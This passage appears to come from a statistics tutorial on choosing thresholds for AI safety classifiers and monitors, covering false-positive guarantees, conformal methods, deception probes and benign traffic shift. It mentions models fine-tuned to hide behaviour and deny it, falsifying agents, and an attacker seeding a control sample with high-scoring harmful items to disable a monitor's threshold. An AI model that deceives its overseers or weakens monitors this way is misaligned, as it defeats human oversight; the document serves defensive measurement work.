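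The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, provided the classifier flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Breaking ties at random would make all ranks equally likely again, and the strict rule never flags more than the top n + 1 − k scores. However, the false-positive rate may fall well below the target, as with the judge that rated inputs from 1 to 10. Gao discovered before submission that an earlier version of the code also flagged scores equal to the threshold, but no test score was tied with it, so the correction changed no decision.

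### A guarantee for one control sample

The false-positive rate can average 1% over all possible control samples and still be higher for the one sample the developer has. If that sample happens to contain too few high-scoring inputs, the cut-off will be too low for as long as it is used. With 999 control inputs and a 1% target, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% is about 46%.

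Neyman–Pearson classification means catching as many positives as possible while keeping the false-positive rate under a limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and, in each, chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false-positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% about half the time, and cross-validation did no better. Their alternative limits the probability that the true rate exceeds the target to a small number δ, such as 5%.

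To see how, let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless inputs exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the cut-off is below q, and that happens only if at least k of the n control scores are below q. Each control score is below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution:

P(true FPR > α) ≤ Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

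Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer takes the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ. With 999 control inputs, a 1% target and δ = 5%, k rises from 990 to 995. Only four control scores then exceed the cut-off, and the average false-positive rate is 0.5%, half the target. With 10,000 inputs the average is about 0.84%, so the developer loses less detection for the same confidence when the sample is larger.

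The highest possible cut-off in this method is the largest control score, k = n. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, which is the chance that every control score falls below q. This has to be at most δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 1% target, the smallest usable sample has 299 inputs, because 299 is the first exponent at which 0.99 to that power falls below 5% (4.95%, compared with 5.004% at 298).

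| Target FPR | Smallest sample for the average guarantee | Smallest sample at 95% confidence | Average FPR with that second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0.033% |

At 95% confidence, the minimum number of control inputs is roughly three divided by the target false-positive rate. A developer with the minimum of 2,995 inputs for a 0.1% target can guarantee that rate, but on average the classifier will run at a third of it and miss harmful inputs it could have caught. Some published test sets, including the smallest one used by McKenzie and colleagues, are too small for either guarantee at 1%.

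Only independent inputs count toward the sample size. In Gao's test of a web-browsing agent, the test runs alone produced 2,237 scores, but the control data came from only 23 independent harmless task templates. Setting a 10% threshold at 95% confidence requires 29 such templates. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, and Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

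Gao also points out that exchangeability is not enough for the high-probability guarantee. Suppose a developer picks one customer at random and collects 299 of that customer's messages. These messages are exchangeable with the customer's next message, so the average guarantee holds for that next message. But they are not independent draws from all customers' traffic, and the true false-positive rate over that traffic could be far above 1%.

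Tong and colleagues train the classifier on half of the harmless data and set the threshold on the other half, which leaves less data for training. They suggest repeating the random split several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. In their simulations, this method kept false positives under control and reduced misses, but their proof covers only a single split.

The average guarantee is usually good enough for comparing two classifiers, especially over several datasets. The 95% guarantee makes more sense when exceeding the limit would have serious consequences, for example when a company has promised customers a maximum refusal rate. A tester should use the same guarantee for both classifiers. Otherwise, with 999 control inputs, the classifier with the average guarantee would run at a false-positive rate of about 1% and the one with the 95% guarantee at about 0.5%, which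 would make the second look worse than it is.

A high-probability guarantee still depends on the test traffic matching the control sample. Gao set a 10% false-positive threshold on 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The excess false positives showed up only in the final test on fresh items, where harmless attempts were flagged in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). Gao calculated that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if both groups came from the same population.

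### Risk control

*Risk control* extends the same reasoning to other kinds of error, as long as the error only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a monitor that checks a model's output step by step during generation. The monitor estimates the probability that the output is safe and raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ. A safe sequence counts as a false alarm if the estimate falls below λ at any step.

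Let R(λ) be the share of the n safe control sequences that would raise an alarm at λ. The first version of their method, conformal risk control, picks the largest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the target rate. If m control sequences raise an alarm, R(λ) is m/n and the left side becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 sequences and a 1% target, m can be at most nine, exactly as under the order-statistic rule. For a simple yes-or-no alarm, then, conformal risk control and the order-statistic rule are the same thing. The second version replaces the average with an upper confidence bound on the rate, and gives a high-probability guarantee like that of Tong and colleagues.

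Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" means a wrong solution, and on two sets of harmful exchanges. The rival method, e-valuator, trains a separate estimator for every step and combines the evidence in a running statistical test. False-alarm rates stayed within the limit except for one version of e-valuator, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on solutions written by a small Mistral model. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions overall, but the simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier, about halfway through.

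Detection depended far more on the signal than on the statistics. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, the signal came from a model fine-tuned on its training portion, and the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. On conversations in which Anthropic's testers tried to provoke a model, the signal came from Llama Guard, and every monitor caught less than 80%. The false-alarm guarantee held in both cases. A further test on mathematics replaced a dedicated checking model with the writing model's own word probabilities, which required no extra computation. With this change, detection at a false-alarm rate near 30% fell from above 90% to around 50%.

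These results confirm that the guarantee holds when control and test sequences come from the same dataset. They are less informative about strict filters, since the signal comparison used targets from 5% to 50%. The method can instead limit the miss rate by using harmful sequences as the control sample, but then the developer has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

### Which harmless inputs to use

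The easiest choice is a public dataset of general instructions such as Alpaca, which is free, contains few harmful items, and lets other researchers use the same inputs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detectors, set the thresholds of its probes and related classifiers to flag 1% of responses to Alpaca instructions. But most such instructions are easy to recognise as harmless, so the threshold may be too low for harmless traffic that is harder to recognise.

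Logged chats such as WildChat are closer to what a product receives, though they include some real misuse. A developer's own logs are closer still, but outsiders can't check a threshold set on private data.

Including hard benign inputs in the control sample raises the threshold. This protects the people most likely to suffer false alarms, such as security professionals, but lets more misuse through. Even a small share of these inputs can cause most of the false alarms. At the rates Kramár and colleagues measured for their prompted judge, a control sample of 95% ordinary coding prompts and 5% harmless security questions would give an overall false-positive rate of about 1%, with the security questions causing about 70% of the false alarms. A target of "1% on harmless inputs" therefore means little unless the tester reports the mixture.

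The remaining option is to set the threshold on harmless outputs from the test scenario itself. This is the best choice for a researcher who wants to know whether a classifier detects the misbehaviour or just the setting. If every deceptive response in a test comes from a stock-trading role-play and every control response comes from ordinary chat, a probe that only detects talk of stock trading will score well. But a developer rarely has harmless examples of a situation that has not yet come up.

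*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, sets its threshold using neutral agent turns. Its probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979 and detects 56.8% of falsifying runs when the threshold flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flags 1%. So even with relevant control data, a modest change in the target false-positive rate can eliminate two-thirds of the detections. The false-positive rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run, so the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm is probably higher than 1% or 2%.

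For a deployed filter, the sensible default is to set the threshold on a sample of expected traffic and report the false-positive rate on hard benign inputs separately. Harmless responses from the same scenario matter more when the goal is to support a scientific claim about what a probe detects.

### A deception probe with a threshold from ordinary chat

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a language model's activations, using true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They scored each response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, then applied it to quite different text, from scenarios in which the model deceives someone.

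*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that the probe separated deceptive responses from control responses with an AUROC above 0.998. On one dataset, the probe missed only 4% of the deceptive responses at its threshold.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the probe's output over each response and choosing the threshold so that 1% of control responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all control responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. With the threshold set as the paper describes, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

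Since detection fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of control responses. Differences in length could explain this. For example, a control set might contain 98 responses of 200 tokens with low scores and two responses of five tokens with high scores. The short responses make up 2% of the responses but only 0.05% of the tokens. The 99th percentile of the token scores is therefore low, and both short responses exceed it, which gives a false-positive rate of 2% instead of the intended 1%. Cooney and colleagues add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as the choice of layer, caused large swings in detection.

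Both the AUROC and the 1% rate compare deceptive responses with ordinary chat. Neither measures how often the probe flags an honest response in the same kind of scenario. The replication gives partial evidence on this. Cooney and colleagues asked models trivia questions they could answer, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, and used a threshold that flagged 1% of Alpaca responses. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the TPR and the specificity. For the probe on Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.84. This fixes the gap between the two rates:

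TPR − FPR = 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68

A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on Alpaca could have any false-positive rate up to 32% on honest answers. The probe caught 69% of lies when it flagged 1% of honest answers, and 88% when it flagged 20%.

The results were much worse on models that the team had fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. On these models, two detectors from earlier research, including this kind of probe, had median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 flags honest and lying answers equally often, but it could be flagging almost none of them or almost all of them. Reporting the share of honest answers flagged in each scenario would show which is happening, and the tester already has the data to do this.

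### Harmful items in the control sample

A few harmful inputs mislabelled as harmless can make a strict threshold much too high, because the threshold depends only on the highest control scores and harmful inputs tend to score high.

With a control sample of 10,000 inputs and a 0.1% target, the rule allows nine scores above the threshold. Suppose ten of the inputs are in fact harmful, a labelling error rate of 0.1%, and are typical of the harmful inputs the classifier is meant to catch. The invented classifier from the first tables catches 80% of harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 55% at 0.01%, so most of the ten mislabelled inputs score high and make up most of the nine scores allowed above the threshold. If the ROC curve runs smoothly between those two points, the threshold settles where the real false-positive rate is about 0.03% and the TPR is about 68%, twelve points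 lower than at the 0.1% target.

With more label errors, the damage no longer depends much on the classifier. If a share ε of the control sample is harmful, the classifier flags at least ε × TPR of the sample. The threshold limits the total to α, so

TPR ≤ α / ε

| Harmful share of control sample | Highest possible TPR at a 0.1% target | At a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 100% |
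| 0.5% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 2% | 5% | 50% |

If 1% of the control sample is misuse mislabelled as harmless, a perfect classifier and a mediocre one would both catch no more than about 10% of misuse at a 0.1% target, so comparing them would show almost nothing. The same labelling errors would distort the results far less at a 1% target, so a control sample that has worked well for years at 1% may be unusable at 0.1%.

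Raw chat logs are hard to use as harmless controls because they contain malicious traffic. If about 8% of traffic is malicious in a broad sense, as *PreAct-Bench* estimates, a general misuse classifier whose threshold flags 0.1% of unfiltered logs could catch at most 1.25% of the malicious traffic. The problem is much smaller for a classifier that targets a rare danger. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the sample of 10,000 would contain about one relevant item.

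Testing on fresh inputs from the same source does not reveal the problem, because the test set contains the same share of mislabelled items and the measured false-positive rate is still the planned 0.1%. The only warning sign is the low TPR, which a tester could easily blame on the classifier.

An attacker who can add items to the control sample can do more damage by choosing the harmful inputs with the highest scores. Shire and Kim simulated this with a sample of 1,000 and a 1% target. When ten of the 1,000 prompts were chosen this way, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. This is a worst case and not an estimate of the effect of ordinary label error. By the same logic, ten well-chosen items among 10,000 would be enough to disable a 0.1% threshold.

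Reviewers only need to clean the highest-scoring part of the sample, which takes little work. For a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate on 10,000 inputs, they can read the 50 highest-scoring items and remove the harmful ones. As long as they remove no more than 40, they have checked every item that could affect the threshold. They may also discard harmless questions that look alarming, which would set the threshold too low and raise the false-positive rate for people who ask such questions. Mixing in some low-scoring items makes this less likely because reviewers can't guess the scores. The developer should not use the classifier to clean the sample. If it drops every control input above 0.99 as "probably harmful", the threshold ends up at or below 0.99 however many harmless inputs score higher.

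## How much error the control sample adds

A threshold can be wrong by chance even when the control sample is clean and matches the traffic. At a 1% target, only nine of 1,000 control scores lie above the threshold. A second sample from the same source would have different top scores, and so would give a different threshold and a different realised false-positive rate. This error carries over to the measured detection rate, and at strict thresholds it is often larger than the error from having few harmful test items.

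### The spread of the realised rate

For each control input, some share of all harmless inputs would score above it. If no scores are tied, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The n shares therefore behave like n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th lowest control score, so the realised FPR is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest share.

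For that number to be close to some value u, n − k of the numbers must fall below u, one must be at u, and the other k − 1 must lie above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the probability density

f(u) = n! / ((n − k)! (k − 1)!) × u^(n − k) × (1 − u)^(k − 1)

which is the Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. The same argument appears in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), a paper on conformal prediction, the branch of statistics that builds guarantees from this kind of ranking. Its papers usually work with *coverage*, which here is one minus the FPR. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)α is a whole number. If scores are tied, the strict rule from the previous section can only make the realised rate lower than this distribution implies.

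For a nominal 1%, the distribution gives these ranges.

| Control inputs | Scores above the threshold | Distribution of realised FPR | 95% range | Chance that it exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | Beta(2, 199) | 0.12% to 2.75% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 9 | Beta(10, 991) | 0.48% to 1.70% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 99 | Beta(100, 9901) | 0.81% to 1.20% | below 0.01% |

The spread depends mainly on the expected number of control scores above the threshold, nα. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note that the standard deviation of the realised FPR, as a fraction of its mean, is roughly 1/√(nα). That is about 32% when nα is 10 and 10% when it is 100. With a 0.1% target and 10,000 control inputs, nα is 10 and the 95% range for the realised FPR is 0.05% to 0.17%. A 1% target with 1,000 inputs has about the same relative uncertainty.

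*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the tail of this distribution determines how often a developer gets an unlucky control sample. Tong and colleagues' stricter rule shifts the distribution down until only 5% of it lies above the target.

Checking the threshold on fresh harmless inputs adds a second error, because the test set is also finite. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of false positives in the test then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution whose rate is drawn from a beta distribution. With 1,000 control inputs and 1,000 harmless test inputs, a threshold set for 1% will give a measured FPR between 0.3% and 2.0% in about 95% of cases, so a measured rate of 2% is weak evidence that the traffic has changed.

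Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for this error when they set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts. They used a one-sided 95% bound and treated a measured rate as clearly above 5% only if it exceeded about 9%.

Testers who treat the threshold as exact will see changes in traffic that have not happened. Suppose the harmless test set is three times as large as the control sample, and the tester tests at the 5% significance level whether the measured FPR is above target. The real variance is about four times what the tester assumes, so the test wrongly reports an excess about 20% of the time. Bates and colleagues prove a matching result for Fisher's combination test, which pools evidence from a batch of new inputs to decide whether any are outliers. With the same three-to-one ratio, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

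Yun and colleagues measured the spread directly for their detector of altered images. They drew 100 random control samples of each size, set a threshold for a 5% FPR on each, and applied every threshold to the same 5,000 harmless images.

| Control images | Standard deviation found | Standard deviation from the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 0.89 points | 1.0 points |
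| 1,000 | 0.59 points | 0.7 points |
| 2,500 | 0.25 points | 0.4 points |

The two columns agree well for small samples but diverge for large ones, because all the samples came from one pool of 5,000 images. Large samples shared many images and so gave similar thresholds. At 5,000, every sample would be the whole pool and the spread would be zero, although the realised rate would still vary between fresh pools of 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

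### From the threshold to the detection rate

The measured TPR has two sources of error. One is the luck of the harmful test set. If the threshold were known exactly, m independent harmful items would give a variance of TPR(1 − TPR)/m, as in an opinion poll. The other is the threshold itself. If the control sample happens to give a realised FPR slightly above α, the classifier operates slightly further to the right on its ROC curve, where it also catches more harmful inputs. With R′(α) for the slope of the curve at α, a small error in the FPR changes the TPR by about R′(α) times as much. The control and test samples are independent, so the variances add:

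Var(measured TPR) ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/m + R′(α)² × α(1 − α)/n

The slope of the ROC curve equals the density of harmful scores at the threshold divided by the density of harmless scores there. At a low FPR, the threshold is far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where their density is tiny. For a good classifier, it is also near the middle of the harmful scores, where their density is high. The curve is therefore steep at a low FPR. For example, a curve that reaches a TPR of 57% at an FPR of 1% gains more than half its height in the first hundredth of the FPR axis.

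Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. The tester has 1,000 control inputs and 500 harmful test items, and wants to estimate the TPR at a 1% FPR.

- The AUROC is 0.96.
- The threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.326, and the TPR there is 56.9%.
- The slope is exp(2.5 × 2.326 − 2.5²/2), or about 14.7.
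- The test items contribute a variance of 0.569 × 0.431 / 500 = 0.00049, a standard deviation of 2.2 points.
- The control sample contributes 14.7² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 = 0.00215, a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

The total standard deviation is 5.1 points, and the control sample accounts for 81% of the variance. The 95% interval for the TPR is therefore about 47% to 67%. A tester who treats the threshold as known would report 53% to 61%, and an interval of that width would contain the true TPR at a 1% FPR only about 60% of the time.

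Collecting more harmful items would hardly help, because even with an unlimited supply the standard deviation would still be 4.6 points. Adding control inputs reduces it much more, as the table shows for the same classifier and 500 harmful items.

| Control inputs | Standard deviation from control sample | From test items | Total | Control sample's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.4 points | 2.2 points | 10.6 points | 96% |
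| 1,000 | 4.6 points | 2.2 points | 5.1 points | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points | 2.7 points | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 4% |

The formula treats the ROC curve as a straight line near α, so the figures for 200 control inputs are rough. The curve itself gives TPRs of 30% and 72% at the two ends of the FPR range for that sample size.

The target rate matters as much as the sample size. At a 5% FPR, the slope for this classifier is 2.7, and 1,000 control inputs add 1.9 points to the standard deviation. At 0.1%, the slope is about 100, and the same sample adds roughly 10 points. The slope can also be far steeper than you would expect from the overall AUROC if an attack produces prompts with nearly identical scores. For one jailbreak family studied by Tehabsim and colleagues, detection rises from 11% to 100% as the FPR moves from 5.4% to 7.6%.

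A related experiment by Yun and colleagues offers a rough check. It covered twelve combinations of dataset and image classifier, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR. Detection rates had a standard deviation of 13.7 points with 100 control images and 8.5 points with 5,000. Most of the 8.5 points probably comes from differences between the twelve combinations. If so, subtracting the variance at 5,000 images from the variance at 100 leaves a standard deviation of about 11 points due to the small control sample. The average detection rate was also lower with 100 images (83.9%) than with 5,000 (88.5%).

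An oracle threshold has the same error, even though its measured FPR is exactly 1%. Its control sample is the test set's own harmless inputs. The n in the formula is the number of those inputs, so a published TPR at 1% FPR from a test set with 200 harmless inputs is as uncertain as the result in the first row of the table.

The narrow interval is correct if a developer has already deployed a threshold and wants to know how much misuse it catches, whatever its FPR turns out to be. The threshold is then a known number, so only the test items add error. The developer needs a separate interval for the FPR, and can't use the result to compare this classifier with another at a 1% FPR.

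### Comparing two classifiers

Running both classifiers on the same control inputs and the same harmful items makes the comparison more precise. A control sample with unusually many alarming but harmless questions will probably raise both thresholds, so part of the error cancels in the difference between the two TPRs.

The *bootstrap* estimates the remaining error by resampling the data that the tester already has.

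1. Draw n inputs at random from the control sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Set a new threshold for each classifier on this draw, using the same rule for both.
3. Draw m items from the harmful test set in the same way.
4. Calculate both TPRs on these items and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

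Each draw must use the same items for both classifiers and repeat step 2. Setting the thresholds once and resampling only the harmful items leaves out the larger source of error.

Suppose two classifiers both have the score distributions in the example above, and their scores on the same input have a correlation of 0.8. The true difference between them is zero.

| Method | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% margin |
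|---|---|---|
| Separate control and test samples for each classifier | 7.3 points | ±14 points |
| Shared samples, thresholds re-set in every draw | 5.6 points | ±11 points |
| Shared samples, thresholds treated as known | 2.0 points (too low) | ±4 points (too narrow) |

With the last method, the tester would declare one of these equally good classifiers significantly better nearly half the time. Sharing the samples helps less than you might expect from a correlation of 0.8, because the thresholds depend only on the highest scores among harmless inputs. If the scores are jointly normal, only about 38% of the inputs in one classifier's top 1% are also in the other's.

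If the harmful set has 50 variations of each of ten requests, resampling individual prompts makes the interval too narrow, so the tester should resample whole groups of variations instead. The same applies to control inputs that come from the same user or task. Tehabsim and colleagues, who used 2,000 bootstrap resamples, point out that their intervals cover only the attack families in the test, not other kinds of jailbreak.

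Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before jailbreak detectors existed. A blood test, like a classifier, gives a number, and a laboratory chooses the cut-off from healthy people so that, for example, 95% of them test negative. In 1950, Greenhouse and Mantel published a method for comparing the sensitivity of two such tests at the same specificity that accounts for error in the cut-offs. Linnet showed in 1987 that treating estimated cut-offs as known leads to too many false claims of a difference. In 1989, Wieand, Gail and two colleagues described a family of statistics that compare tests by their average sensitivity over a chosen range of specificities, for paired or unpaired data. A range with a single point gives the comparison at a fixed FPR, and the full range gives the difference in AUROC.

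These methods use variance formulas like the one above, so they need an estimate of the slope. The slope is hard to estimate at a low FPR because there are few harmless scores from which to estimate a density. The bootstrap avoids estimating the slope directly, which is the main reason to prefer it at moderate rates.

The bootstrap fails when the threshold depends on the top one or two control scores. With 1,000 control inputs and a 0.1% target, the threshold is the highest score. About 63% of bootstrap draws include that input and give the same threshold, and the rest give a lower one. Because no draw can give a higher threshold, the bootstrap can't account for the possibility that the right threshold might lie above every score in the sample, even though the realised FPR at the highest score could be three times the 0.1% target.

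A simple alternative uses ranks. With 1,000 control inputs, the number that score above the true 1% threshold follows a binomial distribution and lies between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time. When it does, the true threshold lies between the 18th-highest and 4th-highest control scores. The tester can report the TPR at these two scores, about 66% and 44% in the example. This range still leaves out the error from the test items, but calculating it doesn't require a slope or any assumption about the shape of the score distribution. At a 0.1% target, this method would give no upper limit on the threshold with 1,000 inputs.

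### Thresholds taken from the test set in malware detection

Antivirus software needs much lower false-positive rates than most chat filters, because a false alarm can disable a legitimate program on many computers. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues examined rates from 1% down to 0.001% in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021). In all the earlier malware studies they knew of, the researchers either took the threshold from the test set or did not explain how they had chosen it.

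Nguyen and colleagues compared this practice with setting the threshold on a separate validation set, using two public collections of Windows programs, EMBER2018 (200,000 test files) and SOREL-20M (about 4.2 million). The TPR at a given FPR differed between the two methods by more than 30% in relative terms for some classifiers, and the gap generally grew as the FPR fell. The gap was smallest for a neural network on SOREL-20M, where the validation set had 2.5 million files. When they shrank that validation set, the errors grew and the lowest FPRs became impossible to estimate.

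They also report each threshold's FPR on the Sophos test files. As a safety margin, they had set every threshold to flag 0.9 times the target rate on the validation files.

| Target FPR | Decision trees: realised FPR | Decision trees: TPR | Neural network: realised FPR | Neural network: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18% | 80.6% | 0.87% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 23.0% | 0.0089% | 90.2% |
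| 0.001% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 0.0004% | 80.2% |

Sampling error cannot explain all of these gaps between intended and actual false-positive rates. At the 0.1% target, the decision trees' threshold was set for a rate of 0.09%, but they flagged 0.149%, an overshoot of about two-thirds. Even if only a tenth of the 2.5 million validation files were benign, more than 200 of them would have scored above the threshold, and chance would typically change the rate by about 7%. The benign test files must have differed from the validation files in a way that affected this classifier. The neural network was close to its intended rate at the same target, so the difference did not affect both classifiers equally. The bottom row is much weaker evidence because it depends on 11 false alarms for the trees and 12 for the network among 2.8 million benign files.

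Nguyen and colleagues use a combined score to compare methods that miss the target FPR by different amounts. The score is the TPR minus the FPR overshoot as a fraction of the target. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and a realised FPR of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, but −9.1 if it was 0.01%. The score is useful as a warning, but it can hide which rate has improved. At the 0.1% target, one of their methods for adjusting the decision trees raises the score from 0.03 to 0.53. The TPR rises by less than one percentage point, and almost all the gain comes from bringing the realised FPR down to 0.097%. Seeing the two rates separately would tell someone more when choosing between the two versions.

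The adjustment uses an *ensemble*, several copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Disagreement between the copies indicates an uncertain score, which the method raises or lowers accordingly. Averaging alone also helped. At a realised FPR of 0.001%, the neural-network ensemble caught 80% of malware, while single networks caught 69% on average. Using an ensemble improves the classifier, unlike a larger control sample, which only improves the measurement.

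By Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb, the reported TPR is unlikely to be accurate if the size of the test set times the desired FPR is less than 100. The relevant size is the number of benign items, and 100 expected false positives correspond to a relative error of about 10% in the FPR. A 1% FPR therefore requires 10,000 benign items, and a 0.1% FPR requires 100,000.

### Ways to reduce the error

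The most reliable way to reduce this error is to collect more control inputs, and harmless text is usually easier to collect than realistic attacks. The extra inputs must be independent and come from the same population. A hundred times as much data from a different source could make the result worse, because it would set the threshold very precisely for the wrong traffic.

Aiming below the target, as Nguyen and colleagues did, protects against exceeding the limit but does not make the measurement more precise. A 10% margin is also too small for most control samples. It covers three standard deviations of the realised FPR when about 1,000 control scores lie above the threshold, but only one when 100 do and about a third of one when ten do. Tong and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the margin according to the sample size.

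Repeated splitting suits a tester who has a single pool of harmless inputs for both setting and checking the threshold. The tester divides the pool at random many times, sets a threshold for each division and averages the results. Averaging removes the variation caused by how the pool is divided, but the variation caused by which inputs are in the pool remains. With a pool of 2,000 and control samples of 1,000, averaging could at best reduce the error the control sample adds in the example from 4.6 points to about 3.3, the same as using all 2,000 inputs to set the threshold.

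The spread across splits is not a confidence interval. If the control part makes up 95% of the pool, the spread will be tiny because all the thresholds will be nearly the same, however unrepresentative the pool is. Shire and Kim re-partition their control data 1,000 times and state that the resulting bands involve no resampling of items. For detection rates, they also calculate intervals by resampling the items.

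Another approach is to assume a shape for the distribution of harmless scores. If it is normal, the tester can estimate its mean and standard deviation and put the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. All 1,000 inputs then help to determine the threshold, and the control sample's contribution in the example falls from 4.6 points to 2.4. But a distribution that looks normal in the middle may not be normal in the top 1%. If it is not, the threshold will be wrong no matter how many inputs the tester collects.

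Extreme value theory offers a weaker assumption. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, with a scale σ and a shape ξ. A positive ξ means a heavy tail and a negative one means that the scores have an upper limit. If a share p of control scores exceeds u, the threshold for a target rate α is

τ = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

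or u + σ × ln(p/α) when ξ is zero. The tester fits σ and ξ to, say, the top 5% of control scores. With 1,000 control inputs that means 50 scores instead of about ten, but the gain is modest. Even if the generalised Pareto distribution holds exactly with ξ = 0, the relative error in the FPR falls only from about 32% to 27% at a 1% target. At 0.1% it falls from about 100% to 78%.

The method is tempting when the target rate is too low for the sample to measure, but that is also when it depends most on its assumptions. Suppose 5% of scores exceed 2.0 and σ is 0.4. Changing ξ from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the threshold for a 1% FPR from 2.60 to 2.70, but moves the threshold for a 0.01% FPR from 3.85 to 5.45. Fifty scores above 2.0 can't distinguish these values of ξ, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.14.

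Harmful-content classifiers also may not produce scores with a smooth tail. Many give scores squeezed against 1, so a tester should fit the logits instead of the probabilities. If security questions make up only 1% of traffic but supply most of the highest scores, a tester who fits the top 5% could be fitting mostly ordinary messages and then extrapolating into a region where security questions dominate. Tail fitting is useful for checking a threshold set from ranks, but it is a poor substitute for the missing data.

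A tester who can't get more data can at least report detection over a range of false-positive rates. The classifier in the example catches 47% of harmful inputs at an FPR of 0.5%, 57% at 1% and 67% at 2%. With 1,000 control inputs, a threshold set for 1% could easily have a realised rate close to either end of that range. If one classifier leads another across the whole range, its lead is less likely to depend on which few control inputs happened to score highest, though leads at neighbouring rates are not independent evidence.

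Anyone who chooses a threshold after looking at the whole curve needs error limits that hold for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues derive such limits. With 1,000 control inputs and 90% confidence, their method limits the realised FPR to at most 1.7% at the threshold set for 1%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the corresponding limit is 1.4%. A more general bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adds 3.9 percentage points at every threshold, which is too wide a margin to be useful at a 1% target.

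## What happens when harmless traffic changes

Even a precisely measured threshold can give the wrong false-positive rate once harmless traffic changes. Traffic can change because a product attracts new users or adds a feature, or because a news story about a poisoning prompts thousands of innocent questions about poisons. This is a *benign shift*, a change in the distribution of harmless inputs between the control sample and deployment.

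### The overall rate is a weighted average

Harmless traffic consists of groups, such as homework, recipes and security research. The overall FPR is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of harmless traffic:

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + … + w_G × FPR_G

The weights w add up to one. Suppose 98% of harmless inputs are ordinary and the classifier flags 0.05% of them. The other 2% are *hard benign inputs*, which resemble harmful inputs, and the classifier flags 2.55% of them. The table shows what happens when their share grows to 6%.

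| Hard share | False alarms from ordinary inputs | False alarms from hard inputs | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.049% | 0.02 × 2.55% = 0.051% | 0.10% |
| 6% | 0.94 × 0.05% = 0.047% | 0.06 × 2.55% = 0.153% | 0.20% |

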